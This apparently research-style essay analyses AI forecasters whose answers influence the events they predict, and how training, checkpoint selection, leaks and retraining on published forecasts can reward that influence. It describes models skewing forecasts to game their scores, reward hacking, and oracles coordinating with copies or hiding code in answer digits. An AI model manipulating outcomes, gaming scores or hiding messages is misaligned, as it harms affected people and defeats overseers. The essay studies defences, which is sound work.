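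Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities according to a fixed rule. One simple rule is that announcing the set must lead to a probability inside it. But 0.1 alone satisfies this, as does 0.9 alone, and so does the useless answer "between 0 and 1". Heitzig's stricter rule allows for readers who narrow the set down and act on part of it. Let f(C) be the probability of success after the oracle announces the set C. The answer must satisfy

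C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

C must contain exactly the probabilities that readers could bring about by acting on C or any part of it. The oracle reports the smallest such set, which exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about ordered sets. Heitzig treats the empty set as a refusal to answer. Because the empty set is part of every set, the reported set always includes the probability that follows a refusal.

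If the oracle reports an interval, it runs from the probability after a refusal to the self-consistent forecast that a user would reach by asking repeatedly, provided two conditions hold. The reaction to a single number must be continuous and never fall as the number rises, and the reaction to a range must lie within the reactions to its individual numbers. Suppose the startup's chance is 0.40 after a refusal. With the reaction function in Heitzig's example, announcing 0.40 lowers the chance to 0.31, announcing 0.31 lowers it to 0.23, and so on down to 0.10. The oracle would report "10% to 40%".

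This interval leaves out the optimistic answer of 0.9, because a founder who starts at 0.40 never reaches it. Heitzig also describes a variant that must include every self-consistent number. In the paper's full example, where wide ranges unsettle the founder, this variant gives a range of 0.1 to 0.9, which treats all possible futures alike but tells the founder much less. Heitzig leaves open which version is better, so a designer still has to choose one, but does so before anyone asks a question.

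The retailer's only self-consistent forecast is the baseline of 0.40, so Heitzig's interval shrinks to that single number if the model estimates the baseline correctly. If the model's estimate is 0.80 instead, it reports 0.80 and the risk rises to 0.52, just as it would with an ordinary answer. Heitzig's rule removes the choice between self-consistent answers, as intended, but a mistaken forecast can still affect the outcome.

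Heitzig also criticises counterfactual questions such as "how likely is this, assuming I never read your answer?", because anyone who reads the answer knows that the assumption is false. This is a good objection to showing users a counterfactual forecast, but it doesn't apply to a scored forecast that stays hidden, because nobody reads it. A developer could in principle keep training on hidden forecasts and give users a range.

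To calculate the range, a model has to estimate f for many announcements, which requires learning how people would react to each one. But each outcome shows only what happened after the announcement that was actually made. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. It is worse in a pipeline that hides every scored forecast and declines related questions, because all its outcomes show what happens when nothing is announced. To learn how lenders react to a range of 30% to 50%, the developer would have to publish such ranges and observe the results, and it could no longer use those questions as hidden ones.

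### What it costs to hold answers back

Refusing to answer hurts users most on the questions they care about most. To hide its view of the retailer, an assistant would also have to refuse the bondholder who wants a valuation and the supplier who wants advice on credit. A filter will miss some of these requests. If it blocks 70% of the relevant answers, k falls from 0.30 to 0.09. If it blocks only questions that mention bankruptcy, k may fall much less.

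Refusals can also reveal which questions the pipeline is scoring. Suppose an assistant declined all 500 of *FutureWorld*'s daily questions and 15 of the other 1,500 candidates for unrelated reasons. A user whose question was declined could be 97% sure that it was on the scored list. To reduce that to 50%, the assistant would have to decline 500 unscored questions as well, which nearly doubles the number of users it turns away.

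A lender might also take a refusal as bad news about the retailer. If the refusal itself raised the probability of bankruptcy from 0.40 to 0.45, the model would learn to give 0.45 as its hidden forecast. The lender would be right to worry if the developer declined only when the hidden forecast was high. The developer should therefore decide which questions to decline before the model makes any forecasts, and the assistant should word every refusal the same way.

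## Forecasts that return in search results and later training text

A developer that hides its forecasts and declines to answer related questions still has to decide when to release them. Releasing a forecast after the event is over can't change the result, but it can change later events. The forecast also stays on the web, where models find it in searches and developers collect it as training text.

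### How long an embargo must last

An embargo on a forecast must last until its question has resolved, along with every later scored question the forecast bears on. For many next-day questions, the embargo can end as soon as the question resolves. A forecast of Dallas's highest temperature is little help in predicting the next day's, and readers can't change the weather. Other daily questions form a series in which a forecast for one day can affect the answer for another. The benchmark that Han and colleagues run alongside *FutureWorld* includes questions about the price of hogs on a given day, and a farmer who reads yesterday's forecast of rising prices may hold animals back from sale today.

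Monthly series make the problem clearer. Suppose the pipeline asks every month whether the retailer will file for bankruptcy before the month ends. The model gives 0.80 for March, the retailer survives, and the developer publishes the forecast on 1 April. The baseline for April is again 0.40. Lenders holding 40% of the debt read the month-old forecast and react half as strongly as they would to a new one, so the response is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The risk of bankruptcy in April rises by

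0.4 × 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.04.

March's grade is unaffected, but the program will grade April's forecast against an outcome that March's forecast influenced.

A forecast published at the end of April can still affect the outcome in May. In a series with no end, the developer has to wait until each forecast is too old to matter. If lenders' response to a forecast halves with every month of its age, the shift it causes falls from 4 points after one month to half a point after four. Forecasts from earlier months would be public too, and if they were all 0.80 and lenders took every one into account, the total shift would be twice that of the newest one alone.

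| Question | Later questions it bears on | Earliest release |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas's highest temperature tomorrow | Hardly any | When the website reports the temperature |
| Tomorrow's hog price | Prices over the next days or weeks | When traders no longer care about the old forecast |
| Whether the retailer files in March | The same question for April, May and so on | Several months later, or when the series ends |
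| Whether Donald Trump visits North Korea by 30 April | The same visit by a later date | After the last deadline in use |

A question with a deadline can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the end. If the developer releases each forecast as soon as its question resolves, every forecast released before a 31 March deadline will be about a company that went bankrupt. Readers would see forecasts of 20% and 40% followed by a bankruptcy each time and conclude that the model underestimates risk. The developer can avoid this by releasing the whole batch after the deadline. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found a related flaw in test sets. At least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark had resolved early, so anyone who knew they had resolved also knew the answer.

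### People who read the forecasts early

An embargo doesn't stop people who can already see the forecasts from trading on them. Suppose a contract on a prediction market costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if the retailer files for bankruptcy. An employee who reads the stored forecast of 0.80 and trusts it expects a profit of 40 cents per contract. Buying pushes the price up, perhaps to 55 cents, and lenders who follow the market see a 55% chance of bankruptcy. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes the same kind of leak with more dangerous information.

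In this case, the stored forecast affects the outcome and therefore its own grade. Withholding the forecast was supposed to prevent this. A bank that pays for early access could have the same effect without betting, by cutting the retailer's credit.

The safest arrangement is to let only the grading program read the forecasts until their release. Some engineers will need access to repair the system, so the developer should log every access and ban those engineers from trading on the questions. An auditor can check the log, but neither the log nor the ban would catch an employee who passes a forecast to a friend.

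### Forecasts and market prices in search results

Han and colleagues leave prediction markets in *FutureWorld*'s search results, and their training reinforces any search habit that improves the model's grade. The model is trained on its own queries but not on the text of the results, so if it forecasts better after looking up a market price, it will learn to look up prices more often.

Seeing market prices usually improves AI forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls the crowd's estimate the most powerful input for questions taken from markets. When Afifi and colleagues hid it, Brier scores worsened by 0.055 to 0.075 for frontier models and by about 0.04 for their own smaller model, several times as much as any effect of training. But some systems do no better than the price alone. *AIA Forecaster* cites an earlier language-model forecaster that had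 market prices in its prompt and scored 0.109, when repeating the price would have scored 0.096.

A market price is good evidence as long as it reflects what other people know, but AI traders increasingly help to set it. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), AI models trade on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket and can search the web for news, forecasts and expert analysis. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which language models traded alongside a market maker and noise traders, who trade without regard to an asset's value. The price stayed closer to the true value when language models made up a larger share of the market. The models estimated that value correctly in the simulation, but if they had all made the same mistake, their trading would presumably have pulled the price towards the wrong value.

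Such a price may already reflect the forecasts of the model that reads it. Suppose human traders alone would put the retailer's risk at 0.40, while the model's other evidence suggests 0.80. The model averages that 0.80 with the market price, and traders who consult its public version have half the influence on that price.

On the first evening, the model sees a price of 0.40 and forecasts 0.60. The traders get the same answer from the public version and move the price to 0.50. The next evening the model forecasts 0.65, and the price rises to 0.525. The forecast settles at about 0.67 and the price at 0.53. The model gives the market price half the weight in its forecast, but the human traders' own estimate ends up with only a third.

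The model can also find its old forecasts directly. If the developer releases March's forecast on 1 April, a search for the April question may return it, and the model may mistake it for someone else's analysis. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar problem with human forecasts. Since May 2023, people on the site Manifold have bet on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and have explained their reasoning. A model could copy their probability from search results or from its training data.

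### Forecasts in later training text

If news sites report that an AI gave the retailer an 80% chance of bankruptcy, next year's models may train on those reports. An embargo only postpones this, because the text stays online once the embargo ends. By then the outcome is usually known, so the new model is unlikely to repeat the old number. The greater danger is that it learns to be pessimistic about similar companies and passes that pessimism on to its users.

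Nobody seems to have tested this with forecasts. The closest experiments use text about how AI systems behave. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents about reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of a task. One set described Anthropic's Claude models as prone to reward hacking, and another said they never did it. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour. In one of their most capable models, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set and fell from 4.7% to 3.5% with the second. Realistic further training removed the worst effects but left some weaker ones.

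In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. They then asked the models to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving an overseer. A model trained without these documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Documents about misaligned systems raised this to 51%, and documents about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9%.

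The good examples also reduced the rate from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no documents, but the bad examples had no effect on those questions. After ordinary chat training, the model with good examples still did best. The model with bad examples did slightly better than the one with no added documents, so the harm did not last.

Like these documents, a news report of an AI forecast describes what an AI did, and a later model may learn to do the same. But the report also contains a claim about the world, which the model can compare with everything else it reads about the retailer. The amount of text also matters. Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind per test question, whereas a forecast about one retailer might appear in a dozen articles.

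A large pipeline that published 500 forecasts a day, each with a 300-token explanation (a token is a word or part of a word), would add about 55 million tokens to the web in a year. Most of the change in Hu and colleagues' models happened within 59 million tokens, but those models were training on nothing else at the time. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of documents, mixed into ordinary text as they would be in a web corpus. One pipeline's forecasts would therefore probably have a small effect, unless many other sites repeated them and the errors were all in the same direction.

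### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Removing every forecast from a training set may still leave traces of the forecaster in it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A "teacher" model is instructed to love owls and then continues lists of numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers. A "student" that starts from the same base model trains on the lists, without seeing the instruction, and afterwards often names the owl as its favourite animal.

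Researchers disagree about when this happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. Wolves appeared in 50.4% of one student model's answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9% without a system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

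Feng and colleagues corrected part of this account by tuning the learning rate separately for each size of add-on. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats, the student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. The effect grew with the number of distinct examples, and producing it when training all the weights took orders of magnitude more of them. A company that trains on millions of model-written answers might have enough. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found it nearly absent in one of the models it tested.

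A student model is much more likely to pick up its teacher's preferences when the two share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this in small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student came from different families, 14% of students did, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

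In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested numerical prediction, which is closer to a forecasting habit than a simple love of owls is. They trained a teacher model to predict the four outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network from its four inputs. The student model then learned only from the teacher's word lists and answers to everyday instructions, after a filter had removed all digits and any words related to the task. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula.

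This worked only when the student trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words. A student that trained on the written words alone learned to answer with four numbers, but those numbers explained none of the variation.

Abilities may pass on more easily when the student already has them to some extent. The same researchers trained a teacher to count letters, and training a student on 11,000 of the teacher's written answers to unrelated instructions raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. Forecasting is probably more like letter counting, since the base model can already do it to some extent.

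This route is probably weak for a competitor that collects text from the web, because web text doesn't include the teacher's probabilities and the competitor usually has a different base model. Ordinary prose can still transmit more than lists of numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which preferences passed between model families through filtered answers to everyday instructions, apparently because the answers kept faint traces that readers could often spot.

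The risk is greater inside the developer's own lab. If the developer trains its public assistant on chat answers written by the forecaster, the two models may share a disposition even though the assistant never saw a forecast. To test for this, the developer can train two copies of the assistant on the same prompts, one with the forecaster's answers and one with the base model's. Dubiński and colleagues used this kind of control, and the model trained on the base model's answers did not improve at counting letters.

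Suppose the forecaster gives a question 0.80 and the base model gives it 0.50. If the two copies answer 0.56 and 0.50, the assistant has picked up 0.06 of a 0.30 difference, a slope of 0.2. The slope averaged over many questions is a causal estimate because the copies differ only in the source of their training answers.

### Date filters and blocklists

Paleka and colleagues list several ways date filters on search results fail. Websites update pages without changing the publication date, and an old article may appear beside a sidebar of new headlines. Search rankings can also reveal what became important later. When they searched for "wuhan" with results limited to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

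Even a perfect date filter would let AI forecasts through, because a forecast comes before the event it predicts. If an article from 10 March quotes the assistant's 80% forecast, it will pass a filter with a cutoff of 11 March. To remove such articles by date, the developer would need a cutoff earlier than the first AI answer about the event, and the model would lose all later news.

Blocking particular websites works better for market prices. *AIA Forecaster* blocks the largest public prediction markets, and Afifi and colleagues also block known copies of such sites. A blocklist still misses a newspaper article that quotes Polymarket. A developer could use a second model, like the one Afifi and colleagues use against leaks, to remove quoted forecasts. The developer would have to test this separately, since a model that recognises outcomes may not recognise forecasts.

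### Keeping a record of released forecasts

A developer can recognise its own forecasts if it keeps a record of the wording, probability, date and checkpoint of each forecast it releases. The record should also include public answers to questions that the pipeline scores. A program can then compare search results and training text with the record and remove the matches. This removes little useful text. By contrast, the keyword filter that Tice and colleagues used to remove discussion of AI flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data.

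The program will find copies and close paraphrases, but it may miss a sentence such as "analysts put the chance of bankruptcy at four in five". It can't remove the AI's influence from a market price, because the price combines everybody's trades. If other people run downloaded copies of the model, the copies' answers won't be in the record. Unless competitors share their records, the developer can remove only its own forecasts.

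### Labelling who said what

Bengio and colleagues would keep such text but label its source. In their training data, only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as a claim by a particular source, with the place and date. A report about the retailer might become "On 10 March, the developer's assistant said that the retailer had an 80% chance of filing by 31 March." That record is true whatever happens to the retailer, and the predictor has to estimate separately how reliable the claim is. If twelve websites repeat the number and the labels trace it to the assistant, the predictor can treat it as one opinion instead of twelve.

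Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for this labelling but not a finished method, and they don't intend to start from an existing language model. Adding labels to ordinary training might achieve much less. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments that implanted facts in models by training them on synthetic documents. Whether the documents mentioned well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none made little difference to how strongly the models believed the facts. A developer that relies on labels should therefore train one copy of its model with them and one without, and check whether the labels reduce the effect of old forecasts on new ones.

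Labels also don't undo a forecast's effect on the world. If the assistant's answers helped push the retailer into bankruptcy, under Bengio and colleagues' rules the bankruptcy can't affect the training run that produced the assistant, but it may enter the dataset for a later one. The next predictor could overestimate how often companies with similar debts fail on their own, unless it also learns from the labelled record that lenders had heard an 80% forecast beforehand.

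## Whether training rewards the influence that remains

In the retailer example, the model still has a k of 0.30 when its scored forecasts are hidden. This influence may be an accident that each update helps to correct, or training may gradually strengthen it. Which happens depends on how the developer turns scores into new weights, and above all whether it compares scores that different models earned while different answers were public.

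### Two ways to improve a score

The expected Brier score of a hidden forecast h, for an event with probability p, is

L = (h − p)² + p(1 − p),

where lower is better. Suppose training shifts the model's disposition slightly, and the hidden forecast and the public answers shift with it. The score then changes at the rate

2(h − p) + k(1 − 2h).

The first term is the effect of forecasting better or worse with p held fixed. The second is the effect of changing the outcome. For a fixed forecast, the score rises by 1 − 2h per unit of p, and p changes by k per unit of the disposition.

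An honest forecaster gives 0.40 for the retailer, and the event's probability is then also 0.40. The first term is zero and the expected score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. But the second term is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so a disposition to forecast slightly lower would improve the score. Lenders would hear better news, the retailer would be safer, and its survival would be easier to predict. The score keeps improving until the forecast reaches 0.325, where the event's probability is 0.3775, the two terms cancel at −0.105 and +0.105, and the expected score is 0.23775.

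A forecaster that is about five points wrong therefore gets a better total score than one that is right. Here the error helps the retailer, but for a company whose baseline is above 0.50, the better-scoring error is in the other direction and makes bankruptcy more likely. The distortion is larger for unlikely events. With k at 0.30, a forecast of zero gets the best expected score for any event with a baseline of 0.21 or less. At a baseline of 0.21, the gap of 21 points is the largest that the bound proved by Oesterheld and colleagues allows for this degree of influence.

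### What an ordinary update responds to

In a policy-gradient step, the model samples each hidden forecast from those it might give. Lenders never hear that sample. They hear separate answers from the assistant, so p is the same whichever hidden forecast the model sampled. The update therefore compares forecasts of an event whose probability is fixed, and on average it includes only the first term.

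Suppose the disposition is at the favoured value of 0.325, and the model draws hidden forecasts of 0.275 and 0.375. The event's probability is 0.3775 in both cases, so the expected scores are 0.2455 and 0.2350. The update favours the higher forecast, which has the better score, and so moves the disposition up, away from the best total score. Updates continue in this direction until the forecast and the probability are both 0.40, where the expected score is 0.24. The reason is clearest in GRPO, which grades all the forecasts in a group against one outcome. If the public answers made that outcome more predictable, they did so for every forecast in the group.

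Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, call this a "stop-gradient", meaning that the calculation treats the outcome as a constant even though the model affects it. They show that updates of this kind converge to a fixed point if they start near it and the public's reaction is smooth and not too strong. The result fails if the developer applies a policy gradient to forecasts that people read, because each sampled forecast then affects its own outcome and the update rewards that influence. Withholding the forecasts removes this incentive, even when k stays at 0.30.

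This protection depends on drawing the public answer separately from the stored forecast. If the developer saves money by having the assistant reuse the stored forecast, or the research transcript behind it, a lucky or unlucky draw affects what the lenders see and the second term returns. Developers should therefore generate public answers from scratch.

Researchers who want the lowest possible loss regard the missing term as a defect. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) gives a one-parameter example in which ordinary gradient descent, if it settles at all, settles at twice the best value. Repeated refitting can jump between the two extremes forever. The paper's algorithm estimates the missing term by comparing past deployments. In the retailer example, a deployed answer of 0.80 leads to a bankruptcy rate of 0.52, and an answer of 0.52 leads to 0.436.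 Dividing the change in the rate, 0.084, by the change in the answer, 0.28, gives a k of 0.30.

Nobody is likely to do this to a language model by accident, because the method requires at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters. Choosing the better of two deployed models is much easier and also reintroduces the second term.

### Choosing between checkpoints

Suppose a developer deploys checkpoint A, with a disposition of 0.40, for several months and then checkpoint B, with a disposition of 0.325. It hides both checkpoints' scored forecasts and grades them. A's expected score is 0.24 and B's is 0.23775, so the developer keeps B. By keeping B, the developer rewards it for how its public answers affected the retailer, even though no training update accounted for that effect through the lenders. The same happens if the developer picks learning rates, prompts or whole generations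 of models by the scores each earned while it was deployed.

Hudson lists four ways the incentive can return even when training passes no gradient through the outcome. One is selection of this kind. The incentive can also return if a model searches for the forecast with the best expected score, if a model trained on history generalises badly to events it can influence, or if a model is built by a method that doesn't use gradients.

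Hudson also gives an example in which the best-scoring forecast does far more harm than in the retailer's case. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%, and for one type of patient this care cuts the risk from 90% to 20%. Gradient descent never settles on a forecast, because forecasts below the threshold are too low and forecasts above it are too high. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the extra care. Its expected Brier score is 0.13, while any forecast above the threshold scores at least 0.41. A developer that tried many models and kept the one with the best record could end up with the forecast that causes the most deaths.

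For the retailer, chance mostly hides the difference between A and B. The score on a single question has a variance of 0.0096 for A and 0.0288 for B. To separate them by two standard errors, the developer needs

4 × (0.0096 + 0.0288) / 0.00225² ≈ 30,000

independent questions for each checkpoint. At the 320 or so usable questions a day in *FutureWorld*, that would take about 95 days per checkpoint. But developers often choose without waiting for a significant result. If this one compared a single day's scores from each, it would pick B about 58% of the time. One such choice matters little, but a long series of them would favour influence.

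The reward for influence grows quickly with k. The table keeps the baseline at 0.40 and compares the honest forecaster with the best-scoring one.

| k | Best-scoring forecast | Event's probability | Expected score (honest: 0.2400) | Questions needed for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.388 | 0.399 | 0.2399 | 5.6 million |
| 0.20 | 0.367 | 0.393 | 0.2393 | 240,000 |
| 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.378 | 0.2378 | 30,000 |
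| 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.2320 | 5,500 |

A developer with little reach can probably ignore this pressure. One whose assistant serves most of the lenders in a market cannot.

### Grading candidates on the same outcomes

The remedy is to have both checkpoints forecast the same questions at the same time and grade them on the same outcomes. Their expected scores then depend on which of them the public can use:

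| Public checkpoint | Event's probability | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4000 | 0.2400 | 0.2456 |
| B | 0.3775 | 0.2355 | 0.2378 |

A scores better than B in both rows. B's public answers make the retailer more predictable, but this improves the scores of A's hidden forecasts as well as B's. B scores better only if the developer compares A's score from the first row with B's from the second, as it does when it judges each checkpoint by its own time in public.

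Scoring both checkpoints on the same outcomes also reduces the number of questions needed to compare them, because most of the luck cancels. When A is public, about 680 questions are enough to separate the two checkpoints by two standard errors. Han and colleagues already compare their nine *FutureWorld* checkpoints on one set of 500 questions, so their comparison cannot reward a checkpoint for making its own questions easier.

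The public checkpoint still has an advantage, because its answers pull the outcome towards its own forecasts. If k is above one half, they pull it more than halfway, and a public B would beat A even on shared outcomes. It is safer to compare the candidates while the public model is not one of them.

Hudson builds the same idea into the reward. Several predictors forecast one event, and each receives its own score minus the others' average. Making the event easier to predict raises everybody's score, so the gain cancels out. Hudson proves that when such predictors advise a decision-maker on which action to take, honest forecasts are an equilibrium in which none of them gains by steering the decision. In toy experiments, this reward also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, faster and more completely than just taking away the incentive did.

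A calibration check is a second safeguard. Events that B forecasts at 32.5% happen 37.75% of the time, and about 340 questions are enough to detect that gap. Ordinary overconfidence can produce the same gap, so it does not prove that selection has rewarded influence, but it is a good reason not to choose B.

### Past questions and earlier models

A new model cannot have influenced past events, so its updates on past questions contain only the first term. The same is true of any choice between candidate models based on a single set of past questions. But a careless comparison can still reward the influence of earlier models.

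Suppose a company offers separate forecasters in two countries with similar retailers, all with a baseline of 0.40 and a k of 0.30. Last year's model forecast 0.40 in the first country and 0.20 in the second, so the bankruptcy rates were 40% and 34%. This year the company trains a new forecaster on each country's past questions. The new models learn to forecast 0.40 and 0.34, and their expected scores are 0.24 and 0.2244. If the company adopts the second country's training recipe everywhere because its forecaster scores better, it rewards the optimism of last year's model. The calibration check would not detect this because both new forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Testing them on the same questions would remove the second one's apparent advantage.

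Training on past questions also doesn't determine what a model will do once it can influence events. Hudson and Treutlein point out that reporting the probability the model believes and reporting whatever has the best expected score give identical answers on historical data. The two rules differ only when a forecast can affect the event. Suppose a forecast of 80% would make the event's probability 80%, and a forecast of 30% would make it 30%. A model following the second rule picks 80%, because its expected Brier score is 0.16 rather than 0.21, while a model following the first has no preference between them. Hudson and Treutlein expect training to favour honest reporting somewhat because it is simpler. A model that maximises its score must work out the honest probability and then do a further calculation that doesn't improve its training score. The argument is plausible, but they offer no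 experiment to support it.

### Experiments with hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how the choice of learning method affects such incentives. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it did not exist, and revealed if the learner would act on it after enough training. They built two very simple tasks in which a learner could do well by solving the problem as intended or by changing its own future data.

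In the first task, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying on the next step. So the learner can make its next prediction easier by accepting an error now. The second task is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its past self. Cooperating subtracts half a point in the current round and adds a full point to the next. The learner is supposed to consider only the current round, so it should always defect.

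Ordinary gradient learners almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their weights. With large populations, the learners often began to exploit their effect on future data, although the measure of success had not changed. Shorter intervals between replacements made the problem worse, and it occurred even when replacement followed every step.

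This last result is surprising, because selection after one step cannot reward a benefit that arrives in the next. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation explains it. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when selection happens. A deployed forecaster is in the same position, because today's outcomes partly reflect what it told people last month. A good score today may therefore reward last month's influence.

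The same correlation can mislead a learner even without a population. In three of five runs, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It seldom changed its action, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, or defected after defecting, for a reward of −½.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. It brought the unwanted behaviour close to normal levels in both tasks, although with ten learners and replacement at every step, cooperation still reached 20%. Context swapping did not work well in a larger simulation of a news recommender. There, population-based training produced more accurate predictions of users' clicks, but users' interests also changed faster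 and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on weak models could have missed it.

The researchers designed these toy environments to include the incentive, and GRPO is not population-based training. But a company that deploys several forecasters, retires those with the worst live records and builds on the best is doing something very similar to population-based training by hand. It could copy context swapping by rotating its checkpoints between markets, so that each makes hidden forecasts about companies whose lenders have been receiving a different checkpoint's answers.

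### When the environment depends on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies the general case, in which rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its action. "Newcomblike" refers to a puzzle in decision theory in which a player can take either one closed box or both that box and a second one, which always contains a smaller prize. Someone who can predict the player's policy has filled the closed box only if the player tends to take it alone. In the paper's version, a player who always takes one box earns 10 and a player who always takes both earns 5. For any given policy, though, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one.

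They prove that if a learner's value estimates become accurate and it increasingly picks the action with the highest value, it can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action in it is the best available to a learner following that policy. In the box puzzle, the learner can settle only on taking both boxes, which earns 5.

This limitation helps when a forecaster's answers are hidden. A forecast of 0.325 is not ratifiable, because when the disposition is 0.325 the event's probability is 0.3775, and a hidden forecast of 0.3775 would score better. The only ratifiable forecast is 0.40. The theorem covers learners that estimate values, not GRPO, but it agrees with the policy-gradient analysis. It does not guarantee that a learner settles. Bell and colleagues describe problems in which some learners never do, as in Hudson's hospital, and the theorem doesn't apply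 to those learners. In the runs where Krueger's Q-learner failed, its estimates for the two actions stayed almost equal, so it had not settled on either action.

Other researchers want to overcome the limitation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate whole policies directly, and implements an agent that does this in small problems. Such an agent could earn 10 in the box puzzle, and a forecaster trained the same way could also find 0.325.

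### Consequence-invariant training

Consequence-invariant training, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in July 2026, bans every such comparison. The ban covers the training objective, the updates and the choice of checkpoints, and it applies to predicted and desired consequences as well as real ones. A developer may compare checkpoints only on the fixed dataset, not by their errors after deployment.

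This is stricter than the two-term analysis requires. In a live pipeline with a public assistant, the assistant's answers affect outcomes that enter the next update. If the forecasts stay hidden and the draws are separate, that update does not reward influence, but Bengio and colleagues would still forbid it. An auditor would then not have to check for reused transcripts or comparisons between deployment periods, but the model could not learn from new outcomes until the next training run.

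A company would find the rule on checkpoints hard to follow. If its deployed forecaster has a bad quarter, the company will want to replace it, but the rule prohibits basing that decision on the quarter's errors. The company could comply by ignoring the live record and testing the current model and its possible replacement on the same fixed set of past questions.

Their safety argument concerns predictors that would cause serious harm through many coordinated errors. They prove a bound of the form

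probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among predictors with the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 50 (invented numbers), the probability would be at most one in 20,000. Consequence-invariance is meant to keep C small, because it means training does not steer towards predictors with particular effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that R and C are both small but do not measure them in a trained system.

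The bound doesn't cover the retailer, because it excludes harm from honest errors, such as a single mistaken forecast that frightens lenders. The paper also states the guarantee for only one predictor and leaves to future work whether it holds when several interact. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover two laboratories whose hidden forecasts respond to each other's public ones.

When several forecasts would come true once people heard them, Bengio and colleagues have the software around the predictor, rather than the model itself, choose one by explicit criteria that people can audit. In the bank-run example with self-consistent forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the operator could openly decide to publish 0.1. That decision would still influence the bank, but a person would make it and could explain it.

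### Models that reason about their copies

A capable model might work out that copies of it are answering the lenders' questions. Hudson and Treutlein distinguish a causal oracle, which considers only the effects of its own answer, from an acausal oracle, which also treats its choice as evidence of what its copies will choose, because they reason the same way.

In the retailer example, a causal oracle treats the probability as fixed, because nobody will read its hidden forecast, and reports 0.40. An acausal oracle treats its own answer as evidence of the public copy's answer. If it answers 0.325, the public copy probably will too, in which case the probability is 0.3775 and the expected score is slightly better. It may therefore report 0.325 even though no update has ever rewarded it for doing so. Making the model concentrate on one question at a time does not rule this out. Hudson and Treutlein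 argue that an acausal oracle might give a slightly worse forecast today because that would be evidence that its copies are doing the same on other days, in ways that make today's event easier to predict.

Early discussions of counterfactual oracles included a more alarming scenario, in which two oracles that expect each other to reason alike could each hide part of a computer program in the last digits of their answers. If someone ran the program, it would give both oracles the highest possible reward. According to the original proposal, this depends on the oracles' decision theories, their incentives and the operators' precautions. Forecasters could hide little code this way, because a day's 500 forecasts, rounded to whole percentages, could carry only about 400 bytes. Nobody reads withheld forecasts before the questions resolve, either. An assistant that writes long answers could hide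 much more.

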